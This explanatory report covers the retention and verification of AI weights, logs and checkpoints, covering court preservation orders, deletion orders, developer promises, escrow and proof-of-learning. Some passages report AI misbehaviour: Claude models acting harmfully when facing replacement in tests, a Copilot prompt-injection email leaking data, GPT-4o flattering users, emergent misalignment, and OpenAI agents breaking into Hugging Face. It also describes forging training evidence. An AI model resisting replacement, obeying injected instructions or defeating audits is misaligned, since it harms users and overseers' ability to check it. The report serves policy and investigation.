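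Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

The exception for legal obligations in Article 17 of the GDPR does not cover American court orders, so OpenAI could not use the order to justify keeping European users' deleted chats. It could have relied on the exception for legal claims, but it would have had to argue that it needed all of those chats to defend a copyright suit in New York.

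The conflict lasted 136 days. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), entered by the US District Court for the Southern District of New York on 9 October, ended OpenAI's general preservation duty as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had listed, most of them apparently news sites, regardless of where the users were.

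In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised conversations, a sample size OpenAI had itself proposed, according to Lee's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). On 12 November OpenAI asked her to withdraw the order, saying it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Wang had rejected OpenAI's proposal to search the sample itself and hand over only the results, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

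In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs record how an earlier version of the system behaved, which the publishers could not learn by questioning ChatGPT now because the filter would block the answers they are looking for.

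On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its data for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI called the accusations false and an attempt to invade its users' privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). In August it denied breaking the preservation order. The penalties could bar it from relying on the 20-million sample in its defence, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). On 2 November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main dispute without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

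### Orders to destroy a model

The FTC, which enforces American consumer-protection law, has used settlements to make companies delete models along with the data used to build them. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company used customers' photos to develop face-recognition software that it sold to businesses, and that it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. The 2021 order gave the company 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with face data from the app's users.

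In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled claims that its Kurbo app had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. It paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and destroy any models or algorithms built with it.

A 2023 settlement banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face-recognition systems for five years, after its system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to delete the system's images and any models derived from them, and tell third parties to do the same. A similar term could apply to an escrow agent holding copies of a model.

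None of the three cases involved a large general-purpose model, so they do not settle whether the commission would ask the same of a developer whose model serves hundreds of millions of people.

Suppose, though, that it did, and that another law required developers to keep every checkpoint for five years. A hypothetical developer trains a model for 26 weeks and saves a checkpoint at the end of each week. In week 10 it adds children's chat records that it had no right to use, so the last 17 checkpoints, including the finished model, are trained partly on those records. The retention law would require the developer to keep all 26, while an order with Everalbum's terms would require it to destroy those 17 within 90 days.

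The FTC's deletion orders usually let a company keep material that another law, a court or a government agency requires it to keep. Under such an order, the developer would keep 17 forbidden snapshots until the five years ran out but could not use them. In Europe, the legal-obligation exception would have much the same effect if the retention duty came from EU law.

The other nine snapshots would help the developer obey the order, because it could resume training from week 9 without the children's records. That would cost less than starting again, and a regulator deciding whether to order the model erased could take that into account.

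### Ways to satisfy both duties

One compromise is a sealed copy, which the holder keeps but may open only on set conditions. Restriction under Article 18 of the GDPR is similar. A firm may store the data but can do little else with them without the person's consent or a purpose such as a legal claim. A person whose data were processed unlawfully can choose restriction over erasure, but the firm cannot impose it on someone who wants the data erased. Sealing suits an FTC-style order better because the company loses the commercial benefit of the model, although whatever the model absorbed from the data remains in its weights.

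Whether a sealed copy must be deleted may also depend on who holds it. In draft guidelines of July 2026, the EDPB accepts that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). An escrow agent with an encrypted checkpoint and no key could therefore argue that it holds no personal data, but a developer that kept the key could not. An investigator who later opened the checkpoint would also have duties under the GDPR.

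Lawmakers could instead let firms delete as usual and suspend deletion only during an investigation. This fits the GDPR's exception for legal claims and would not affect most users, but it depends on someone acting in time. Wang issued her order in May 2025, 111 days after her refusal in January. By then, OpenAI's 30-day policy allowed it to purge any chat that a user had deleted before mid-April. In the insurer's case, the vendor would have deleted some of its copies before anyone noticed the mistake. An automatic trigger, such as an incident report, would remove the wait for a judge, but firms could still delete records in the weeks before anyone notices the harm.

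Memory could be kept for less time than weights because it identifies people more readily. The insurer might keep memory snapshots for six months and logs until the time for legal claims ran out, while its vendor might keep checkpoints for five years. After six months, an investigator could no longer check whether an old memory entry had caused a wrong answer. The weights would also be kept longest, although one person's data are hardest to remove from them.

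Removing identities works best for logs. Stein was satisfied that removing identifying details, shrinking the sample from tens of billions of chats to 20 million and limiting access adequately protected users. Free text is hard to clean, though, since a user who describes a rare illness and a small town may be identifiable without a name. Cleaning can also damage the evidence. Replacing every name in a chat that reproduces a news article means the text no longer matches the article. For weights, removing identities means unlearning or retraining, and either produces a different model from the one that acted.

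The last possibility is to delete the item and keep its hash. For a checkpoint this raises little privacy concern, since the hash does not reveal the weights. If a copy of a destroyed model later turned up on a rival's servers, the hash could identify it, provided nobody had altered the file. A hash could not show that the developer had destroyed every copy, which is why the Everalbum order also required a sworn statement.

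Keeping a hash is riskier for agent memory, because an entry may be as short as "prefers phone calls", which someone could guess and check against the hash. The insurer's platform clears the hash when it redacts an entry. This protects the person but leaves no way to verify a copy of the entry that someone produces later.

A hash cannot be used to find out anything new about how a destroyed model behaved. A regulator that orders a developer to destroy a model could therefore have an auditor test it first, and the 90 days Everalbum had may be long enough for that. The test results could be kept after the model is destroyed if they contained no personal data, but they would cover only what the auditor thought to test.

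## What have developers promised, and what stricter schemes have been proposed?

No AI law yet requires a developer to keep a model it has stopped selling, but one large developer has promised to do so. That promise includes no way for an outsider to check whether the developer has kept it, and the stricter schemes researchers have proposed would mostly add one.

### Anthropic's promise

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models deployed "for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives four reasons. Some users prefer an older model, and researchers can learn by comparing old models with new ones. In tests built on fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had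 no other recourse, and Anthropic hopes that gentler retirements will make this less likely. The fourth, which the company calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

Anthropic's reasons for the promise do not include helping auditors or courts, and its scope reflects that. The promise covers weights but does not mention instructions, scaffolding, safeguards or training snapshots. For example, it would preserve the weights of Opus 4.6, but not the five system versions that a user could have encountered under that name in spring 2026. Anthropic also does not promise to give anyone the hashes of the files it stores, so an outsider would have to trust the company that an old file was the right one. It is also slightly unclear how far back the promise reaches. "All publicly released models" ought to include Claude 1, which Anthropic retired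 in 2024, but "moving forward" could limit the promise to later models.

Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement, records any preferences the model expresses about future models, and keeps the transcript with the weights. It does not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard interview protocol and published a support page.

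Anthropic has since both narrowed and extended the promise. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's description of how it wants its models to behave, allows an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete the weights, so an order like Everalbum's would override the promise. Anthropic also says there that it will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist. It does not say who would then hold them, though an escrow agent would be an obvious candidate.

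Keeping a model does not mean that customers can still run it. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, after which requests to it fail, according to *Model deprecations*, the company's public list of current and retired models. Opus 4.1, whose full name includes the date 5 August 2025, stopped accepting requests on 5 August 2026. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, published the following month, keeps it available to paying users of the Claude app and, on request, to developers. Anthropic does not promise the same for other models, because the cost of offering old models rises roughly in proportion to their number.

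No outside body enforces these promises. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, as it did with Everalbum, but it would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. That would probably be hard, since few people are likely to have chosen Claude because of what happens to its weights after retirement.

### Other developers

OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable commitment. The closest OpenAI has come is an April 2025 social-media post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote as GPT-4 left ChatGPT that the company would keep the model's weights on a special hard drive for future historians. The post covers only that model and sets no terms. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, though he wanted more done to keep old models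 accessible.

These companies may keep old models even though they have not promised to. A developer has commercial reasons to keep a major release, and would probably do so for some years without telling anyone. Meta has also published the weights of its Llama models, so copies will survive whatever Meta does. Those copies would not settle a dispute about an assistant that Meta itself ran on a Llama model, because they do not include the instructions and filters that Meta added.

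### A moral argument for keeping weights

The idea of preserving models for their own sake is older than Anthropic's promise. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman recommend storing enough information about the most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later. They reason that nobody knows whether such systems have interests, but if they do, a future society could revive them and treat them better only if that information still exists. Storage costs little, and they suggest that something like 0.1% of the budget for running a system might be a reasonable amount to spend on it.

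A stricter proposal would keep far more than Anthropic does. Ideally, a developer would save the full state of each running copy when it shuts down, including an agent's memory and context. If that is too expensive, the developer should save the trained model, the random seeds and everything users typed, so that it can reproduce the state exactly. The proposal treats every instance as worth saving, while an investigator needs only one copy of each version and the state of the agents involved in an incident. Saving all this also conflicts with the GDPR's storage-limitation principle, since what users typed is often personal data.

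The argument's strength depends on whether current systems could have interests and whether storing a file that nobody runs would serve those interests. Someone who doubts both can still accept the modest version, Anthropic's promise, because it costs little and helps researchers anyway. The argument is a weaker basis for law, because it gives no reason to let an outsider inspect the weights and it counts against orders to destroy a model, which regulators already use.

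### Registries and hashes

The least intrusive of the stricter schemes leave the model with its developer and give the government only information about it. A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, would require developers to register large models with the government, without handing over the models or their training data. It would also make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or to buy its services.

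McKernon and colleagues proposed a more detailed version the following year. A government agency would run their registry directly. It would cover models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, with lower thresholds for models in fields such as biology and cyber-attacks. Only approved officials could read the entries, but anyone could look up whether a model was registered. Businesses would have to check that a model was registered before using it, and developers who failed to register would pay fines set as a share of their turnover.

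The scheme's weak point for an investigator is how it handles updates. Developers could group similar models into a family and report in full only on the most capable. A new version would need a full entry if it exceeded that model by some margin, such as 20% in size, computing power or training data. Otherwise, the developer could report only the new version's name, unless the family was several years old. In the insurer's case, the vendor would probably have reported only the name of the updated model.

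The proposed contents do not include hashes, but *AI Identification* (2026), a paper in *Sustainability*, proposes a registry based on them. A hash of the model's weights would be its official identifier, recorded with a readable code on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite. At set checkpoints, the developer would supply a zero-knowledge proof to show cryptographically that it holds the registered weights without revealing them.

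Comparing hashes cannot show how much the weights have changed, so the paper adds a score that estimates how different two files are. A large enough difference would trigger a new registration. However, a slight adjustment to the weights can alter behaviour a great deal, while rounding them to save memory can change most of the file and leave behaviour almost the same. The paper therefore treats the score only as a screening signal. It describes a design but does not test it on real models. For disputes, it would be safer to record every hash and let the investigator decide which differences matter.

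### Change logs and access for investigators

A hash identifies a version but doesn't show what changed. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep a change log for each new version, covering the training data, feedback and methods used to produce it and any changes to the scaffolding. They also propose that developers and deployers keep complete logs of the inputs and outputs of every component of each agent for an initial period, which could be extended if someone needed to investigate. The initial period would be longer for agents that handle money or work in other risky settings. Privacy and storage costs would limit how long the logs could be kept.

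Their case study concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. In 2025 researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw but did not explain in its public notices why the assistant followed the instructions. Ezell and colleagues argue that, to find out, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the model's reasoning, the logs of the surrounding software, and the change log of Microsoft's defences before and after the fix.

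In severe cases, the proposal would also give investigators access to the model version and runtime environment involved in the incident. They would work on the developer's premises or through a special connection, so the weights would stay where they were. This is the closest the proposal comes to a rule on keeping weights, since a developer that had deleted the checkpoint could not provide the same version. The recommendations on what to retain list documents, logs and change records, but not weights.

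### A legal duty to keep the weights, and the fate of Regulation AT

A law could close that gap by requiring developers to store each released checkpoint, and the software needed to run it, for a fixed number of years. Nobody appears to have published a detailed case for such a law. The law would extend existing ideas, chiefly the access that Ezell and colleagues want and the archiving duty in the medical-software standard IEC 62304. Its drafters would have to decide what counts as a release when a developer ships new weights every few hours, and on what terms officials could demand access.

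American regulators have already argued over the second question. Software places a large share of the orders on financial markets, and in August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes after a botched software update. On 24 November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees American futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). The rule would have required firms that traded by algorithm to test and monitor their systems, and some to register with the agency for the first time.

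They would also have had to keep a repository of all the source code they used in live trading, with a record of who had made each material change, when and why. The CFTC's ordinary record-keeping rule would have applied to this repository, requiring firms to keep the records for five years and open them to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request.

The trading industry objected strongly to the last part. A firm's source code contains its trading strategies, and a leak could let a competitor copy them or trade against them. The proposal would have let officials see the code without a subpoena. If a firm refuses to comply with a subpoena, the agency must persuade a judge to enforce it, whereas a firm that refuses a routine inspection has already broken a rule. Critics also doubted that the government could keep the code safe. Earlier in 2015, the Office of Personnel Management had disclosed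 the theft of millions of federal employees' records. McKernon and colleagues mention the same breach when they argue against recording details of developers' hardware in their registry.

On 4 November 2016 the CFTC published a revised version. It took source code out of the ordinary inspection rule but still required firms to keep it for five years. Officials could obtain it by subpoena or by a "special call", a demand that the commissioners would have to approve by vote. The revision also limited the rule to firms trading at least 20,000 contracts a day on average. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo, the plan's leading critic inside the agency, voted against it. He thought the special call still bypassed the subpoena process and the protection it gives property owners.

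The CFTC never adopted either version. Giancarlo became its chairman in 2017, and on 25 June 2020, under his successor Heath Tarbert, the agency withdrew the whole proposal. That December it adopted general principles instead, which require exchanges to have rules for preventing and detecting disruptions caused by electronic trading. The principles do not cover traders' source code.

No court ruled on Regulation AT, so its failure does not show that such a rule would be unlawful. Much of the opposition was to officials' access to code rather than to its storage, and many trading firms already kept old versions of their code. An AI retention law might therefore meet less resistance if it required developers to keep weights but let officials see them only with a subpoena or court order. Developers would still have more to lose than the traders did, because a model's weights are most of the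 finished product, whereas a thief would still have to run a trading business to use a trading firm's code.

### Escrow

Escrow puts a third party between the developer and the government, which would answer part of the traders' complaint. In commercial software the customer usually pays, and a contract between customer, supplier and agent sets the triggers for releasing the source code. Typical triggers are the supplier's bankruptcy, the end of its business, or a failure to maintain the software as agreed. When the customer claims that a trigger has occurred, the agent notifies the supplier, which normally has a short period, often ten working days, to object. If it objects, the agent keeps the code until an arbitrator or court decides. A released copy comes with a limited licence, usually for maintaining the customer's own system and not for selling a rival product. American bankruptcy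 law lets customers keep their rights under such an agreement even if the supplier's trustee rejects the main contract.

A deposit is worth little if nobody can use it, so escrow agents also sell verification. At the simplest level, the agent checks that the files are present, readable and free of viruses. For a higher fee, it will compile the source code into a working program using only the deposited materials and instructions. It can then compare the result with the program the customer runs. This test catches common faults such as a missing library, an expired licence key or an undocumented build step.

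Applying this to AI would take several changes. To rebuild a model from its ingredients, the escrow agent would have to repeat the training, which would be extremely expensive for a large model, although training snapshots allow cheaper partial checks. The agent would do better to load the deposited weights and run them. On release day, the developer could record the model's answers to a few thousand fixed prompts, along with the probabilities it gave to each word. The agent would run the same prompts on the deposited copy and compare the results. They would not match exactly, because different chips round differently, so the contract would have to specify an acceptable difference. If only the developer had suitable chips, the test would depend on the developer's hardware and so be less independent.

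Release from escrow would also have to work differently. A customer who receives source code takes a copy away, but with model weights it would usually be safer to let an investigator run the model under supervision at a secure site, without removing the file. Encryption could keep the escrow agent from running the model, but whoever held the keys would become a target, a problem familiar from the long dispute over key escrow.

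Software escrow protects a customer if its supplier fails. The largest change would be to protect an investigator against a supplier that is solvent, well advised and possibly unwilling to help. The people harmed would not be parties to the contract, and a developer would be unlikely to volunteer to let their lawyers trigger a release. A statute would therefore have to set the release conditions, name who may invoke them and say who pays the escrow agent, because an agent that depends on a few large developers for its income has reason to interpret the conditions in their favour.

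Patent law already has a deposit system with public rules. An inventor who patents a new microorganism often cannot describe it well enough for anyone else to reproduce it. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, the inventor instead deposits a sample with a recognised culture collection, which must test that it is alive and keep it for at least 30 years. Patent law decides who may have a sample and when. Model weights pose the same problem, since no written description of a model would let an investigator reproduce its behaviour. But patent deposits exist so that the public can eventually use the invention, and a developer would not want the public to use its weights.

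Proposals to escrow model weights seem to exist only in outline. One would have the developer deposit a copy whose hash matches the deployed system and agree in advance when to release it, for example once public models surpass it on every risk the developer tracks. Outsiders could then check the developer's old safety tests against the model itself. Waiting until the model is obsolete removes much of the commercial objection, but the scheme would do little for the insurer's customers, who need an answer while the model is still valuable.

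### Deposit with a government

The most intrusive design would have developers deposit model weights with a public agency. No detailed proposal for this appears to have been published, and neither registry proposal would require it. The closest existing rules cover books and software. Publishers in many countries must give copies of their books to a national library. The US Copyright Office collects source code from owners who register software, but it normally asks for only the first and last 25 pages and lets them black out trade secrets.

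If an agency had its own copies, no bankrupt, careless or hostile developer could delete the evidence. But foreign intelligence services would try hard to steal the collection, and foreign developers would have reason to stay out of the market. A state would also have to consider its trade agreements. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, in force since 2020, forbids its members to demand source code from each other's companies as a condition of selling software, but a regulator or court may still order a company to preserve code and make it available for a specific investigation. Weights are not source code in the usual sense, so it is uncertain whether the ban covers them.

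Governments can also examine models without owning copies. Before OpenAI released its o1 model, the British and American AI safety institutes tested it with the company. Ezell and colleagues suggest similar programmes for investigating incidents.

| Design | Who holds the model | What the holder keeps | When outsiders get access | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry, with or without hashes | Developer; the registry holds only facts or hashes | Nothing required beyond the registered facts | Officials read the entries; the public checks whether a model is registered | McKernon and colleagues, without hashes; *AI Identification*, with them |
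| Change logs and supervised access | Developer, with the deployer keeping its own logs | Logs, change logs, system documents | On request; the model itself after severe incidents | Ezell and colleagues |
| Legal duty to keep weights | Developer | Released checkpoints and the software to run them | Subpoena, court order or a regulator's demand, depending on the law | Apparently nobody in full; extends existing ideas |
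| Escrow | Independent agent | The same, plus recorded test answers | Conditions in a contract or statute | Outline proposals only |
| Government deposit | Public agency | The same | Whenever the agency chooses, unless the law limits it | Apparently nobody |

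## What can auditors and investigators learn from a retained version?

Stored checkpoints can help show whether an update introduced a fault, or when in training a behaviour appeared. Reconstructing a particular incident is harder, because the investigator also needs records that disappear much sooner than the weights.

### What the investigator can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by the investigator's access. With white-box access, the investigator has the weights, training data and training records. With grey-box access, they have the system's logs, instructions, tool records and retrieval store (the documents the system can look up), but not the model. With black-box access, they see only inputs, outputs and timing. Real access is often patchier, and an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the system prompt.

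In a hypothetical case, a financial firm's agent pushes a fraudulent product, and three parties investigate the same events but reach different findings. The model's provider has white-box access and traces the behaviour, with high confidence, to poisoned examples in the data it used for fine-tuning, a later round of training on a smaller dataset. The firm can use its logs to show that a suspect entry in the retrieval store does not produce the behaviour by itself and that its policy checks ran as configured, so it reaches its finding with medium confidence. The regulator can only build a substitute model that imitates the agent's answers. It can show that the harm was systematic, but its confidence is low because it can't tell whether the cause lay in the model or in what the model was given to read.

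Nobody has yet tested this framework on a collection of real investigations. The provider's "high confidence" also needs some discounting, because methods for tracing a behaviour to training examples are approximate in large models and hard for anyone else to reproduce. Only the provider can make the finding, and it has an interest in the result. Escrow or supervised access would help most here, because a regulator could repeat the analysis instead of accepting the provider's account.

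### The evidence that disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with memory and ending with archived disks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar nine-layer order for AI systems. The table applies it to the insurer's agent on day 42, when the claims handler noticed the error.

| Evidence, shortest-lived first | How long it lasts | What the insurer and vendor still have |
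|---|---|---|
| Working memory of the chips running the model | Until a later step or request overwrites it | Nothing |
| The full text the model received | Until the request ends, unless someone logged it | Nothing |
| Requests and tool calls in transit | An instant, unless someone was already recording the traffic | Nothing |
| Memory of the computers running the agent's software | Until the software restarts, and it is hard to interpret | Nothing |
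| Logs of requests and answers | As long as the holder chooses, if logging was on | The insurer's log; the vendor's copies from the last 30 days |
| Retrieval store | Until someone edits a document | The current policy database |
| Agent memory and records of its actions | As long as the software keeps them | The 40,000 memories and their edit history |
| Weights and checkpoints | Until the developer deletes them | The vendor's checkpoints from before and after the update |
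| Training data and training records | Until the developer deletes them | The vendor's training data, but no training snapshots |

The developer holds the durable evidence at the bottom of the table, and the party that first notices the harm usually can't get access to it. Most of the evidence at the top is lost unless someone set up recording before the incident. A law that covered only weights would stop a developer from deleting them, but it would not preserve the text that the insurer's agent was reading when it gave a wrong answer.

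### Matching a file to the model that acted

A matching hash does not show that the developer's servers were running the file under test. Recent methods try to link a stored file to the training that produced it and to the outputs computed from it. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that runs the training job itself, then records and signs hashes of the model and the job's other products so that a verifier can detect any later change. The prototype handles only fairly simple models that classify or estimate from tables and images. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider's customer starts from a trusted hash of the model's weights and checks that the provider computed a given output by passing the input through every layer of the model with those weights. If the vendor had supported such a check at the time, it could have shown the insurer which checkpoint answered each customer.

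### Comparing two versions

An investigator with two checkpoints can subtract one from the other to find which weights changed, but this seldom explains a change in behaviour. It is more useful to give both versions the same inputs and compare their outputs.

The insurer needs to know whether the wrong answers about slow leaks came from the vendor's new weights or from its own new instructions. Suppose the two companies cooperate and test every combination of old and new weights and instructions on the same 1,000 questions about leaks. The table gives invented counts of wrong answers for each combination.

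| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 2 | 3 |
| New weights | 4 | 90 |

Neither change does much harm alone, but together they produce the fault. If the vendor had deleted the old checkpoint, the companies could have filled in only the bottom row. The jump from 4 to 90 would then have made the insurer's instructions look like the whole cause.

Something similar may have happened to OpenAI. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users. As Ezell and colleagues recount, OpenAI later wrote that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. The cause was not obvious even though the company had complete access to its own system.

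### Finding when a behaviour arose

Developers who save checkpoints during training can test them in order and see when a behaviour first appears. Researchers have done this with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked open models as they were fine-tuned on a narrow task and found that harmful behaviour typically appeared late, after a model had completed 75% to 100% of its learning on that task. A developer with closely spaced checkpoints could therefore go back to one that had learned most of the task without picking up the harmful behaviour.

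The same researchers could not do this with GPT-4o because they had no access to its intermediate checkpoints. They tried to create some by fine-tuning on 100 examples at a time, but portions that were too small produced no measurable change, and portions that were too large skipped the point at which the behaviour appeared. Instead, they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, to 0.03 times its usual value. This avoided 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. They estimate that they could have avoided 95% to 100% of the misalignment with real checkpoints, but they extrapolated that figure from the open models.

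How often a developer needs to save checkpoints depends on the training method. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, measured misalignment by grading a model's answers to 44 prompts. Misalignment appeared in far fewer training steps when the model learned from example answers than when it learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own attempts. In either case, a law that required developers to keep only released checkpoints would preserve the model that ended up misaligned, but none of the earlier checkpoints that could show when the misalignment appeared.

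### Re-running an incident

An investigator with the right checkpoint may still fail to reproduce the answer that caused the harm. A model normally picks each word partly at random, and one different word early in an answer can change everything after it. Ezell and colleagues therefore want incident reports to include the temperature and the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add other conditions, including the state of the tools and the retrieval store, how the software prepared the input, and which model the provider routed the request to.

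Failing to reproduce an answer is therefore weak evidence that the model did not give it. If the insurer's agent answers a certain question wrongly 2% of the time, an investigator who asks it ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no error. The investigator would have to ask 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Investigators can also replay a recording of an agent's run instead of running the model again. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes software that records a run in a sealed file and replays it using the model's stored responses, so the investigator does not need the model. In the developer's own tests, no replay contacted a live model in any of ten scenarios, but only two of ten tasks that used tools ran to completion, because the software substituted stored responses for the model but not for the tools. The seal exposed all three kinds of tampering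 tested, though whoever holds the signing key could still seal a false record.

Investigators can use this kind of replay to see what the agent's software did with an answer, but they need to run the model to find out how often the model would give that answer or whether different instructions would have prevented it.

### Checking how a model was trained

Training snapshots let an outsider check a developer's account of how it made a model. A regulator might want to know, for example, whether a developer that promised to retrain without children's records did so. Repeating the whole run would tell the regulator little. Shavit points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that it would take as much compute as the original, and that small hardware differences would make the two runs diverge.

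Jia and colleagues proposed a cheaper check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), and Shavit adapted it to rules on large training runs. The verifier repeats only parts of the run, each starting from a saved snapshot, which leaves less time for the results to drift. In recent designs, such as *SciCheck* (2026), the check works roughly as follows:

1. The developer saves snapshots at regular intervals, which divide the run into segments, and records the settings and the order of the training data.
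2. It computes a hash of every snapshot and gives the verifier a single hash that covers them all, so it can't replace any of them later.
3. Only then does the verifier draw some segments at random. A developer that knew the choice in advance could train those segments honestly and fake the rest.
4. For each chosen segment, the developer hands over the opening snapshot, the data and the closing weights, and the verifier checks the snapshots against the hash.
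5. The verifier trains from the opening snapshot on the same data and compares its result with the developer's.

The two results will rarely be identical, so the verifier needs a tolerance. *SciCheck* uses the error

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the opening weights, w′ the developer's closing weights and ŵ the verifier's own result. The top line is the distance between the two results, and the bottom line is how far the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved by 10 units and the results are 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. To choose the tolerance, the verifier repeats segments of a run of its own, which it knows to be honest, takes the largest error and adds a margin. The tolerance must also be smaller than the distance between two models trained separately on the same data, or the verifier might accept a different run altogether.

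#### How many segments to check

Suppose that a run has 100 segments, the developer has falsified 5, and the verifier checks 20. The verifier leaves 80 segments unchecked. The chance that all 5 falsified segments are among them is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32

so the verifier catches the developer about 68% of the time, at roughly a fifth of the original training compute. Reaching 95% would take 45 segments. If the developer had falsified only one segment, checking 20 would catch it just 20% of the time.

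Dividing the run into more segments greatly reduces the compute needed for the check. If 50 of 1,000 segments are falsified, checking 20 has a nearly 65% chance of detecting it and takes about 2% of the training compute. However, the developer has to store ten times as many snapshots, and the verifier may need a looser tolerance because the weights change less over a short segment, which makes hardware differences larger relative to that change.

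These figures assume that the verifier recognises every falsified segment it checks. Jia and colleagues propose that the verifier check the largest changes in each pass through the data, because they reason that faked runs tend to contain big jumps. A developer that knew this rule could try to keep its jumps small, which is a reason to choose segments at random.

#### Attacks on the check

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed how to forge evidence of training. Starting from a finished model, the attacker builds false intermediate snapshots and adjusts the data until each training step appears to lead from one snapshot to the next. This takes fewer resources than honest training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a cruder method, in which the developer's supposed training code overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data.

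*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combines a few compute-heavy re-runs with lighter tests of every training segment. The verifier looks for unusual jumps in the weights or in the model's performance on data held back from training. It can also test whether each snapshot has memorized the data that the developer says it has just used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests also limiting the developer's means to cheat. If the verifier can confirm that the developer runs no large undeclared jobs, the developer has less computing power to prepare a forgery.

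A tolerance also lets a model's owner hide small omissions. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) showed that an owner can construct a plausible training log that leaves out a particular item the model was trained on. The check is therefore better at detecting the omission of a whole dataset than of one person's record. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, claim to determine exactly whether a run included or excluded given data. Their method takes quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour throughout training and requires an occasional re-run. They tested it on language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial models.

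One safeguard in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* does not work when the data are generated during training, as in some reinforcement learning. Cursor's retraining of Composer on users' reactions is probably an example. To re-run the training, the verifier needs the developer's code and data, which the developer will want to protect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing the re-runs in a data centre that both sides trust. It also suggests that chips could record signed hashes of the weights they hold, which would tie the snapshots to what the hardware did, and estimates that this is one to five years away.

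### The Hugging Face investigation

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 led to an unusually full public account of what investigators could learn from retained records. OpenAI investigated internally and invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI.

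The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the improvised message board the agents had used, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning text. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts and added the rest after METR pointed out gaps. By matching a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, the investigators estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

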